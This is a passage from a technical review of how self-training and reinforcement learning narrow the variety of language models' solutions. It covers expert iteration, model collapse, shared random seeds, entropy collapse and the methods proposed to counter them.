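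Polu and colleagues also generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, and supplied proofs only for 100 separate easy ones. At the hardest level, repeated sampling and retraining proved 6 of 800 inequalities, while sampling alone proved none. Among the roughly 25,000 theorems used for training, the number proved rose from 17,390 to 19,476 in eight rounds, and some of the proofs differed from the human-written ones. They did not measure how varied the proofs were.

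In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) ran expert iteration on grade-school math problems with two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. In each round, they sampled 96 solutions per problem, discarded wrong ones and duplicates, and retrained the base model on the rest. They measured variety by counting distinct solutions in two ways, by exact text and by the sequence of calculations.

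Both counts, of distinct texts and of distinct calculations, rose during the first two rounds, when accuracy was also improving fastest. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that a better model can write more distinct correct solutions to the same problem. After that, the variety of calculations leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy still rose a little. The variety of the larger model's calculations peaked in the second round, but a count of distinct texts would not have shown this, because its wording kept getting more varied until almost every solution had a unique text.

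Another experiment started from a model that had already trained on human-written solutions. Expert iteration raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41% to 48% and its pass@96 from 72% to 80%. However, a model that trained for half as long on the human solutions already had a pass@96 of 76%. Longer training on the same human solutions had reduced the number of different correct solutions the model found per problem from 3.7 to 2.9. Expert iteration therefore recovered some lost variety, but the models rarely found solutions that a lightly trained model could not.

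### Rising accuracy and falling variety

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) uses the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases in which accuracy rises while other abilities decline. It compares three ways of training a model on its own answers: training on correct answers; preference training, which makes the correct answer in a pair more likely relative to the incorrect one; and alternating between the two.

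The alternating method raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Under all three methods, both correct and incorrect answers became less varied in wording, equations and meaning (measured by comparing numerical representations of the sentences).

Wu and colleagues then collected the problems that a later model solved in one attempt and the first model did not. When they gave the first model up to 64 attempts, it solved nearly all of them, so most of the improvement came from choosing better among answers the model could already write. The test is weak for one of the four datasets, which is multiple choice, because 64 varied guesses would usually include the right option. The hardest inequalities in Polu and colleagues' experiment are a counterexample, since sampling alone never solved them. That training set contained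 problems at every level of difficulty, so success on easier problems could prepare the model for harder ones.

The gains from training on GSM8K did not carry over to harder problems. On algebra questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, two of the three methods reduced accuracy. Preference training increased overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

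*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed a similar loop for nine rounds, while most experiments at the time stopped after three to five. Each round sampled 32 solutions per MATH problem from Mistral-7B and continued training the latest model on those with correct answers. Accuracy improved more and more slowly, and the share of distinct equations among correct solutions fell sharply. Pass@32 rose at first, then fell.

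The table gives their results on MATH. The last column shows how often 32 samples included at least four different correct solutions.

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Four different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Own correct solutions, restarting each round | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Own correct solutions, continuing from the latest model | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
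| Continuing, with a reward model that scores each step | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Continued training on correct solutions lowered pass@32 by 3.6 points compared with training on human solutions, but it raised the share of problems with four different correct solutions by 7 points. The model became more reliable on problems it could already solve but stopped solving some that it had solved only rarely.

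B-STaR, the method in the last row, adjusts two settings before each round: the sampling temperature and the minimum score a solution needs to enter the training data. It tries different values on 600 problems and picks those that maximize the average of

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions selected for a problem, $n'$ is the number of those that are correct and different from one another, and $n^*$ is the number wanted. If 16 are wanted, selecting only two correct solutions scores 0.125 and selecting 64 of which 16 are correct scores 0.25. Selecting 16 of which 14 are correct scores 0.77.

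B-STaR raised the temperature from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. A weak model needs a low temperature to write enough correct solutions, whereas a model whose solutions have become less varied needs a higher one to write different ones. Adjusting only the temperature raised accuracy on MATH from 23.2% to 25.0%, and adjusting both settings raised it to 27.8%. With a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose less, from 27.8% to 29.2%.

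### Why a correctness check does not protect variety

A check removes wrong solutions but doesn't change how common each method is among the correct ones. If a model correctly solves a problem 20 times by one method and once by another, all 21 solutions pass, and the common method makes up 95% of the training data for that problem. The check also doesn't prevent sampling loss, because a rare method can pass only if it appears in the sample.

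Keeping only correct solutions also changes the mix of problems in the training data. If the model attempts each problem 32 times, a problem it solves 90% of the time contributes about 29 correct solutions, while one it solves 3% of the time contributes about one. Without a limit on the number of solutions per problem, most of the examples come from problems the model can already solve. This could explain part of Wu and colleagues' finding that training helped more with easy problems than with hard ones.

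In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on datasets whose solutions had recognizable formats, such as short programs or ordinary prose. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. The models quickly converged on a single format, usually the most accurate one.

In one case, however, doubling the amount of one dataset in the initial training made the model settle on that dataset's format, even though another format was more accurate before reinforcement learning began. Overall accuracy fell. Rewarding correct answers did not correct the preference the model had acquired in its initial training.

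Zeng and colleagues found that solutions stayed more varied when a reward model scored every step. They suggest that checking only the final answer tends to select similar lines of reasoning, while scoring each step keeps a wider range of good ones. They did not test this explanation, and a reward model that scores one style higher could just as easily narrow the selection.

### Model collapse in unchecked text

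Without a check, random variation can eliminate good approaches and preserve bad ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *model collapse* for what happens when models deteriorate because they train on text from earlier models. Rare content disappears first, and later the output may cover only a small part of the original range.

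The simplest case has no neural network. Each generation draws $M$ samples from a list of options, and each option's share of the samples becomes its probability in the next generation. Options are lost through sampling alone, without any selection, because an option missing from one generation's samples never returns. Eventually only one option remains, and each option's chance of being that one equals its probability at the start.

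In the five-direction example, optimizer proposals would have a 60% chance of being the last direction left, and systems code would have only a 1% chance. The 90% success rate of systems code would not affect its chance. Checking results would at least favor systems code in any round that included it.

The loss is slow if the samples are independent and the model exactly reproduces each direction's share of them. With $M$ samples per round, the chance that two randomly chosen proposals follow different directions is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/M$ each round. That chance takes about 44 rounds to halve with 64 samples per round, and about 1,450 with 2,100. If common alternatives disappear within a few rounds, something other than this sampling loss is probably responsible.

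Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They then measured perplexity on real articles, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well. The first model scored 34. Training later generations only on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, while mixing in 10% of the original data in each generation raised it only slightly. The experiment with original data also made twice as many passes over the training data, so the comparison is not exact.

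Later generations of the model produced more text that the first model would have given a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Beam search, which the researchers used to generate the training data, probably contributed to the first change. It looks for the most probable continuations, so the data were already more concentrated on likely text than the model's own distribution.

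Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that models keep getting worse only if old data is discarded. They trained language models on simple children's stories and had each generation write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting real stories. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals, the models stayed as good or improved. Training only on generated stories, but on as many as the accumulated set contained, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

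The corresponding result has been proved for linear regression. If each generation's data replace the previous data, every generation adds the same error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the error from one. If data accumulate instead, the $i$-th generation adds only $1/i^2$ as much error as the first, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the error from one generation. If the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only generated data, the $i$-th generation adds $1/i$ as much error as the first, so the total reaches 5.2 times the error from one generation after 100 generations and keeps growing without limit.

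Rare content can disappear even when average error is bounded. In an experiment with images of faces, replacing the data eventually led to nearly identical faces. Accumulating the data preserved broad differences such as gender, but the faces still lost details such as glasses, and test error rose slowly. For a loop that needs to preserve unusual approaches, losing such details matters more than the average error indicates.

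### Reused random seeds

A software setting can cause a much faster collapse. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) examines vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Users can make results repeatable by setting a seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. If a user gives one seed to a whole batch of requests, vLLM uses the same random numbers for every request.

To choose the next token, vLLM draws a random number for each token in the vocabulary, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the highest result. This is mathematically equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the log probabilities, as Gumbel AlphaZero does. If a token has probability $p$ and its draw is $x$, its chance of being picked, averaged over the other tokens' draws, is

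$$w_x(p) = e^{-x(1-p)/p} .$$

A token with a probability of 5% and a draw of 0.01 has an 83% chance of being selected. This is harmless if every request has its own draws, because the token is still selected 5% of the time on average. But if the whole batch shares the draw, the token is likely to appear at the same position in many unrelated texts. If training on those texts raises its probability to 10%, the same draw in the next generation would give it a 91% chance of being selected.

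Liu and Han ran this loop on small open models. In each generation, the model wrote continuations of 4,200 short Wikipedia passages, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on those. They tested four ways of choosing seeds and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This table shows that share after three generations for two models, both of which started between 0.98 and 1.

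| Seeds | Same for the whole batch | Same in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| A fixed seed for each request | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| A new seed for each request | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid collapse occurred only with both sharing and repetition. Across seven models from five families, one fixed seed reduced the measure to between 0.045 and 0.38 in three generations, while independent seeds kept it at 0.98 or above. In the most affected runs, almost every text eventually contained the same phrase.

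Using a new shared seed for each generation reduced the problem but did not remove it. One phrase spread to 15% of StableLM-3B's texts by the eighth generation, and a phrase in another model's texts reached 30%. The effect did not appear at a temperature of 0.7, probably because random draws matter less when the most likely tokens are more probable relative to the rest.

Changing the seed afterwards restored only part of the lost diversity. Liu and Han gave each request its own seed when sampling from a StableLM-2-1.6B model that had gone through three generations of collapse. The share of unique sequences rose from 0.15 to 0.82, but 46% of the texts still opened with the favored phrase because training had made the model itself more likely to produce it.

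Liu and Han found the same problem in a published model-collapse experiment, whose code sent 64 identical requests with the same seed and settings. In the data released for one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies that such requests would produce. Liu and Han did not establish how much this affected the experiment's conclusions. A research policy that sent the same prompt 64 times this way could get 64 copies of one proposal.

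With independent seeds, five of the eight models tested changed slowly, as the theory of accumulated error predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. One of those three wrote nonsense and then long runs of punctuation while its share of unique sequences stayed near 1, so that score alone would have suggested healthy variety. Most combinations of model and seed rule had only one run, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters, but the gap between the seed rules was far larger than the differences between repeated runs.

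### One model or several

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether several models could correct errors that a single model would reinforce. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally among the models, and trained them on it. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each model in a group of 16 had one-sixteenth as much as a single model trained alone.

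Each group's score was its models' average perplexity on real text. The single model had the best running average for the first three rounds with OPT-125M and the first two with GPT-2, but over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average with both. The single model started well because it trained on all of the real text, then deteriorated quickly. In individual rounds, it ranked first only at the start, before the groups began training on generated text. The group of 16 started poorly and improved.

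Using larger models of 350 million parameters raised the best number of models over ten rounds from 4 to 16, mainly because collapse was worse in small groups. Replacing 10% of the generated data with real text helped the single model most and reduced the differences between groups, but the best number of models still increased with the number of rounds.

Hodel and West offer two explanations. The first is that a model learns little from text it would have written anyway, so text from other models is more useful to it. The second is that splitting the data leaves each model with a smaller amount of bad data to train on once quality has declined. This second effect would help even if the models were almost identical. Follow-up tests suggest that the amount of data per model does not fully explain the result, but the main experiment does not separate the two effects.

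Their evidence about exploration is also indirect, because perplexity measures how well models predict text, not how many approaches they produce. The models generated text without a correctness check, and most of the experiments used beam search. In a loop with such a check, pooling could make the models more alike by spreading the same successful solutions to all of them.

### Restarting, removing duplicates and selecting for variety

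Restarting from the base model each round prevents changes in the weights from building up directly. Havrilla and colleagues considered restarting crucial for the best performance. Zeng and colleagues preferred to continue from the latest model because repeated restarts are impractical with large or constantly growing datasets.

In Zeng and colleagues' results, restarting gave a pass@32 of 60.0%, compared with 57.2% for continuing, but restarting produced four different correct solutions for fewer problems. With the step-level reward model, the two approaches had almost the same pass@32, at 62.8% and 62.6%. The method that restarted also used longer rounds, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not show a large benefit for variety from restarting.

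*Break Step* shows why restarting from the base model in every generation may not prevent collapse. Its collapsing runs restarted this way, but the narrowing still passed from one generation to the next through the generated text. With independent seeds, StableLM-2-1.6B kept about the same variety whether each generation restarted from the base model or continued from the previous generation's model.

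The effect of removing duplicates from the training data depends on what counts as a duplicate. Polu and colleagues removed repeated proof steps across all rounds and found this important for keeping the loop stable. Their proofs were written in Lean, whose commands leave relatively little room for rewording. In Havrilla and colleagues' experiment, the larger model eventually wrote solutions that all differed as text but often repeated the same calculations, so an exact text match would have found almost nothing to remove, and comparing the calculations would have found more. Neither team reports a run without duplicate removal, which would show the size of its effect.

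Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, selected training examples for their variety. They started with a random solution to a problem and repeatedly added the one that most increased the variety of the set. This alone tended to pick odd, low-quality solutions, so they removed outliers first. They also let each round choose from the solutions of all earlier rounds.

They tested each change in six rounds of preference training with Mistral-7B. The table shows each method's best round, with 50 solutions sampled per training problem. Variety is how large a share of the word sequences in correct solutions are distinct.

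| Method | GSM8K variety | GSM8K pass@1 | MATH variety | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.309 | 71.8% | 0.612 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| Keeping earlier solutions | 0.348 | 71.6% | 0.635 | 19.0% | 60.6% |
| Selecting for variety | 0.440 | 71.6% | 0.694 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| Both | 0.448 | 72.2% | 0.692 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

Together, the two changes increased variety by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, with most of the increase coming from selection. Keeping earlier solutions was less reliable. With 10 samples per problem instead of 50, it slightly reduced variety on MATH, from 0.647 to 0.636. The model had written these solutions itself, so unlike the original text in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, they could not restore anything it had never written.

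Sampling more solutions did not remove the need to select among them. When Qin and colleagues increased the number of samples from 10 to 50 under the standard method, variety fell from 0.345 to 0.309 on GSM8K and from 0.647 to 0.612 on MATH.

The extra variety did not help the model solve more problems. Pass@50 on MATH was two points lower with both changes than with the standard method, and on GSM8K it stayed at about 97%, which left little room to improve. Distinct word sequences can come from new wording or from new ways to solve problems the model already solves. If selection had preserved methods that worked on otherwise unsolved problems, pass@50 on MATH should have risen.

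## Falling entropy in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model samples several solutions to each problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and a method such as GRPO uses the rewards to update the model before it samples again. The expert-iteration experiments on math retrained a model only a few times, but an RLVR run makes hundreds or thousands of updates, so a slight bias toward common solutions can add up quickly.

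Researchers usually track narrowing in these runs by averaging token entropy over everything the model writes. Without countermeasures, this average tends to fall close to zero early in training. Several methods can keep it higher, but models with higher entropy don't always solve more problems.

### The early fall in entropy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on math and coding problems. In each round, they sampled eight solutions to each of 512 problems and dropped the problems on which all eight were right or all eight were wrong. They used no KL penalty and no entropy bonus.

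On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so accuracy improved little in the last two-thirds of training.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fits the relationship between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$ in all of these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b .$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between models and datasets. With entropy measured in natural logarithms, $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing among at each step. It equals 2 when two tokens are equally likely and 1 when one token has all the probability. The formula therefore sets a ceiling of $b - a$, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. If $a$ were 20 percentage points (an invented value), a model with an entropy of 0.5 could still gain about 13 points, and one with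 an entropy of 0.1 only about 2.

Using a fit to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 points on math and 1.2 on code. Three reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve, which suggests that the coefficients depend on the model and the data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both coefficients also changed smoothly with model size.

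Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to falling entropy, not to a limit of reinforcement learning. They note that other teams had seen different patterns with other models or other training data. The formula doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither caused the other.

### Why entropy falls

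A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Suppose that training could adjust each logit separately. A small change in one logit then changes the entropy at the rate

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H) .$$

Entropy is the average of $-\log p$, so the term in brackets is positive for tokens with an above-average log probability and negative for the rest. Raising the logit of a likely token lowers entropy, and raising the logit of an unlikely one increases it. Adding up the changes over all tokens gives

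$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\log p_i + H)\,\Delta z_i = -\text{Cov}(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i) .$$

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to get larger increases. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which proposes another way to control entropy, gives the same derivation.

The size of each increase depends on the algorithm. In ordinary policy gradient training, it is $\eta\, p_i A_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_i$ is the token's advantage. The same extra factor of $p_i$ favors common outcomes in Sinha and colleagues' analysis. Natural policy gradient, a variant, removes this factor, leaving $\eta A_i$. Under both algorithms, entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when the best tokens are rare.

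In the five-direction example, the best direction, systems code, succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 1% of proposals. With natural policy gradient, the covariance between log probability and advantage is −0.014, so entropy rises at first. If the optimizer direction, which makes up 60% of proposals, had the 90% success rate instead, the covariance would be 0.131 and entropy would fall about nine times as fast as it rose in the original case.

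Pretrained models are usually closer to the second case, since they have learned enough math to assign good tokens a higher probability. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was highest on easy problems, where the model's confidence is most often justified. A small number of tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the average covariance was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65.

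Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trace the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers that of every other token. The model samples likely tokens most often, so their probabilities rise most often. A negative advantage has the opposite effect.

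To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary GRPO and with some tokens left out. Entropy ended at 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, 0.015 when tokens with negative advantages were left out, and 0.88 when tokens with positive advantages were left out. The model that learned only from its failures still averaged 42.7% accuracy on five math benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO.

Reusing samples makes entropy fall faster. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch and at 0.018 with four. Training on fewer problems, or on problems more similar to each other, also tended to lower entropy.

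### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The standard remedy for falling entropy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, multiplied by a coefficient, to the objective. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy grew out of control. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the model was no more accurate than those trained with other methods.

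A KL penalty also stabilized entropy in their tests, but it reduced accuracy. The penalty doesn't reliably protect rare solutions either. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) added one with a coefficient of 0.001 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. It left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although the formula for the KL-penalized optimum suggests it should protect alternative solutions more.

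An adaptive bonus is easier to tune. It applies only when entropy is below a target, and it grows stronger while entropy stays below it. Jin and colleagues set the target at the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Entropy dropped sharply, recovered, and then fluctuated around the target. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, reached 34.0%, versus 31.4% for ordinary GRPO. The model therefore improved without a lasting drop in entropy, which should be impossible under the formula fitted to uncontrolled runs.

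*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage instead. It reports that entropy is high at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, this method made the collapse slightly worse but gave slightly higher accuracy than GRPO. The collapse probably worsened because the term raises the advantage of whichever token the model chose at an uncertain point, and training then makes that choice more certain.

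### Looser clipping

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples, and it limits how far those updates can move each token's probability. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model sampled it. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.8 times its original value.

The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 90% can never become 1.2 times as likely, but one at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the limit from 1.2 to 1.28. If a 1% token reached the limit in every batch, it would need 22 batches to pass 50% with a limit of 1.2 and 16 with a limit of 1.28.

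In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this small change raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. Loosening the lower limit, so that unsuccessful tokens could lose more probability, reduced entropy further. The analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same direction for both effects.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) isolates the effect of clipping by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, which give the model nothing to learn. Without clipping, the model's entropy rose during training. The paper concludes that clipping reduces entropy, and warns against taking lower entropy as a sign of better performance.

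The looser limit raises entropy but does not steer it toward a particular level. Cui and colleagues found that it improved accuracy early in training, but the run then became unstable, and accuracy leveled off and declined.

### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Since a few tokens cause much of the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues restrict only those. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the average. Their Clip-Cov method drops 0.02% of the batch's tokens from the update, chosen at random from those for which this product is between 1 and 5. KL-Cov penalizes changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest products, but keeps those tokens in the update. It applies to the top 0.2% of tokens in the 7B model and the top 0.02% in the 32B model.

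When entropy under GRPO had leveled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than 10 times as high. Changing the strength of either method raised or lowered the entropy, and KL-Cov gave the steadier curves. On the 32B model, KL-Cov raised accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. The looser upper limit did nearly as well on the 2024 problems (35.6%) but not on the 2025 ones (22.3%). Gains on the 7B model were much smaller, averaging about 2 points.

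Jin and colleagues did not find the same advantage on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clip-Cov matched GRPO's average accuracy and KL-Cov fell slightly below it, but both raised pass@64 on math. Randomly dropping a few tokens with positive advantages gave about the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov, so choosing the tokens by covariance may matter less than weakening positive updates.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of lessons from training runs, recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus or looser clipping. But in one of its runs with Clip-Cov, the model did well early on and its responses later became much shorter. In other runs, low entropy coincided with useful improvement.

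### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

All of these methods act throughout training. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead wait for signs of collapse and then go back to a saved copy of the model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching the web and examining images, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls per question.

In such a task, one early decision can determine which person or source the agent investigates for the rest of the attempt. A small drop in token entropy may therefore remove whole lines of inquiry. But entropy also falls when an agent has learned something useful, so Tai and colleagues treat the fall as a collapse only if it is sharp and the average score has stopped changing. Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row.

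Training then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring both the model and the optimizer's internal state. The entropy bonus is increased to 0.005, and the learning rate is reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the main run, training resumed from step 20. Compared with the original run after that step, entropy eventually recovered, the model moved away from its reference more slowly, and validation scores were higher.

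This is one rescue in one run, and it changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Going back to an earlier checkpoint has the clear advantage of undoing changes in the weights, whereas better sampling from a collapsed model restored only part of the lost variety in Liu and Han's experiment with random seeds. Repeating five steps would also take only a few hours, since collecting the 512 attempts for each step took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps.

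### What entropy does and does not predict

The table gives Jin and colleagues' results for several of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All the models were trained only on math. Accuracy is averaged over 64 samples per problem.

| Method | Final entropy | Math accuracy | Math pass@64 | Pass@64 on code and instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
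| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
| Looser upper clip | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 51.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 50.7% |
| Failures only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

Final entropy varied by a factor of about 50 across methods, while math accuracy varied by less than 3 points. Methods that kept entropy above 0.1 scored about 2 to 5 points higher than GRPO on math pass@64, but the method with the highest entropy did not score best. These differences are uncertain because some of the benchmarks are small. AIME, for example, has 30 problems a year, so solving one more adds 3.3 points to that score.

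Outside math, every trained model had a lower pass@64 than the untrained one, and keeping entropy high did not prevent this drop. How entropy related to accuracy during training also depended on the task. On a coding benchmark, accuracy rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The correlation was 0.63 on instruction following and close to zero on most of the math benchmarks.

Entropy was a better guide to the variety of a model's responses, which rose and fell with it. Lower entropy was also related to overconfidence. Before training, the model gave its correct solutions higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap, and settings that lowered entropy further made this worse. After entropy collapses, a model's confidence is therefore less useful for choosing among its samples.

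Even so, token entropy can rise while final answers become less varied. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in some RLVR models. Similarly, a research-idea generator from Alibaba kept its wording varied while its methods narrowed. In such cases, a control that acts on tokens can meet its entropy target without preserving alternative solutions.

### How strong exploration must be when the reward is agreement

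Researchers mostly choose the strength of a bonus by trial and error. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate the strength needed for one family of rewards. They study training without known answers, in which the model is rewarded when its answer agrees with other samples. The best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), rewards the most common answer in each group, which reinforces what the model already prefers even when the majority is wrong.

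The analysis treats the answers to a single problem as a table of probabilities and works out where training can settle. In the simplest case, an answer's reward is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and a term with coefficient $c$ pulls the probabilities toward an even spread. With $n$ possible answers, the boundaries $c = 1/n$ and $c = n/(4(n-1))$ separate three regimes, shown here for ten answers.

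| Strength of exploration, $c$ | Outcome of training |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer takes over |
| Between 0.10 and 0.28 | Depends on how concentrated the model was at the start |
| Above 0.28 | The probabilities stay spread out or become so again |

In the middle regime, suppose one answer leads with a share $M$ below one-half and the rest are equally likely. The leading answer fails to take over if

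$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M) .$$

For ten answers, the required strength is 0.18 when the leading answer has 20% and 0.23 when it has 30%. When it has half, the strength must be above 0.28. Preventing a collapse therefore takes the least strength early on, and a setting that would have prevented a collapse may be too weak to reverse it. This may be why *Long-MDR* returned to a checkpoint from before the collapse, though its agent trained on a different reward.

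A bonus for rare answers has a threshold of its own. Each sample gets an extra reward of $-c\log(N/G)$, where $N$ is the number of samples in the group of $G$ that gave the same answer. Near collapse, a typical informative group has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer earns 1 for being in the majority. The other one earns nothing for agreement, but its bonus is larger by $c\log(G-1)$. It comes out ahead only if

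$$c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)} ,$$

which is 0.37 for groups of 16 and 0.24 for groups of 64.

This holds if the bonus enters the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one dissenting answer, the standard deviation of the majority reward is 0.24, so the division stretches the gap between the two answers from 1 to about 4.1. A bonus added before the division gets stretched by the same factor, while one added afterwards has to overcome the larger gap. Hwang and Hwang calculate these thresholds:

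| Bonus | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Added after, answers still varied | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Added after, nearly collapsed | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

GRPO's usual KL penalty and entropy bonus are also applied after the division, so their effective strength changes as the policy narrows. Raising the sampling temperature changes how fast the policy collapses in this model but does not prevent the collapse.

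Hwang and Hwang tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 math problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. They used groups of 8 and counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples that contained an answer. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the tracked problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before the division kept this share below 2% in all six runs, while adding the same bonus after the division left 62% to 77% collapsed.

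Adding a bonus to prevent collapse raised pass@32 from 56.1% with TTRL alone to 71.0%, but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%, erasing nearly all of the gain over the untrained model's 35.4%. When a separate model chose the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 52.6% with TTRL alone, 56.9% with the bonus, and 60.3% with the untrained model. With this selection method, the bonus reduced the harm from training on majority answers, but not training at all gave better results.

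In the idealized model, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes which answer is most likely, so it can't correct a wrong majority answer. A verifier can make a rare correct answer the most likely one, because it rewards that answer and gives common wrong ones nothing. The thresholds therefore don't apply to the experiments with checked answers, and 0.37 is not a suitable general setting for GRPO.

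### Whether training removes solutions or reorders them

A loop that keeps searching depends mainly on which problems a trained model can still solve when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with the models they started from on math, code and problems with images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

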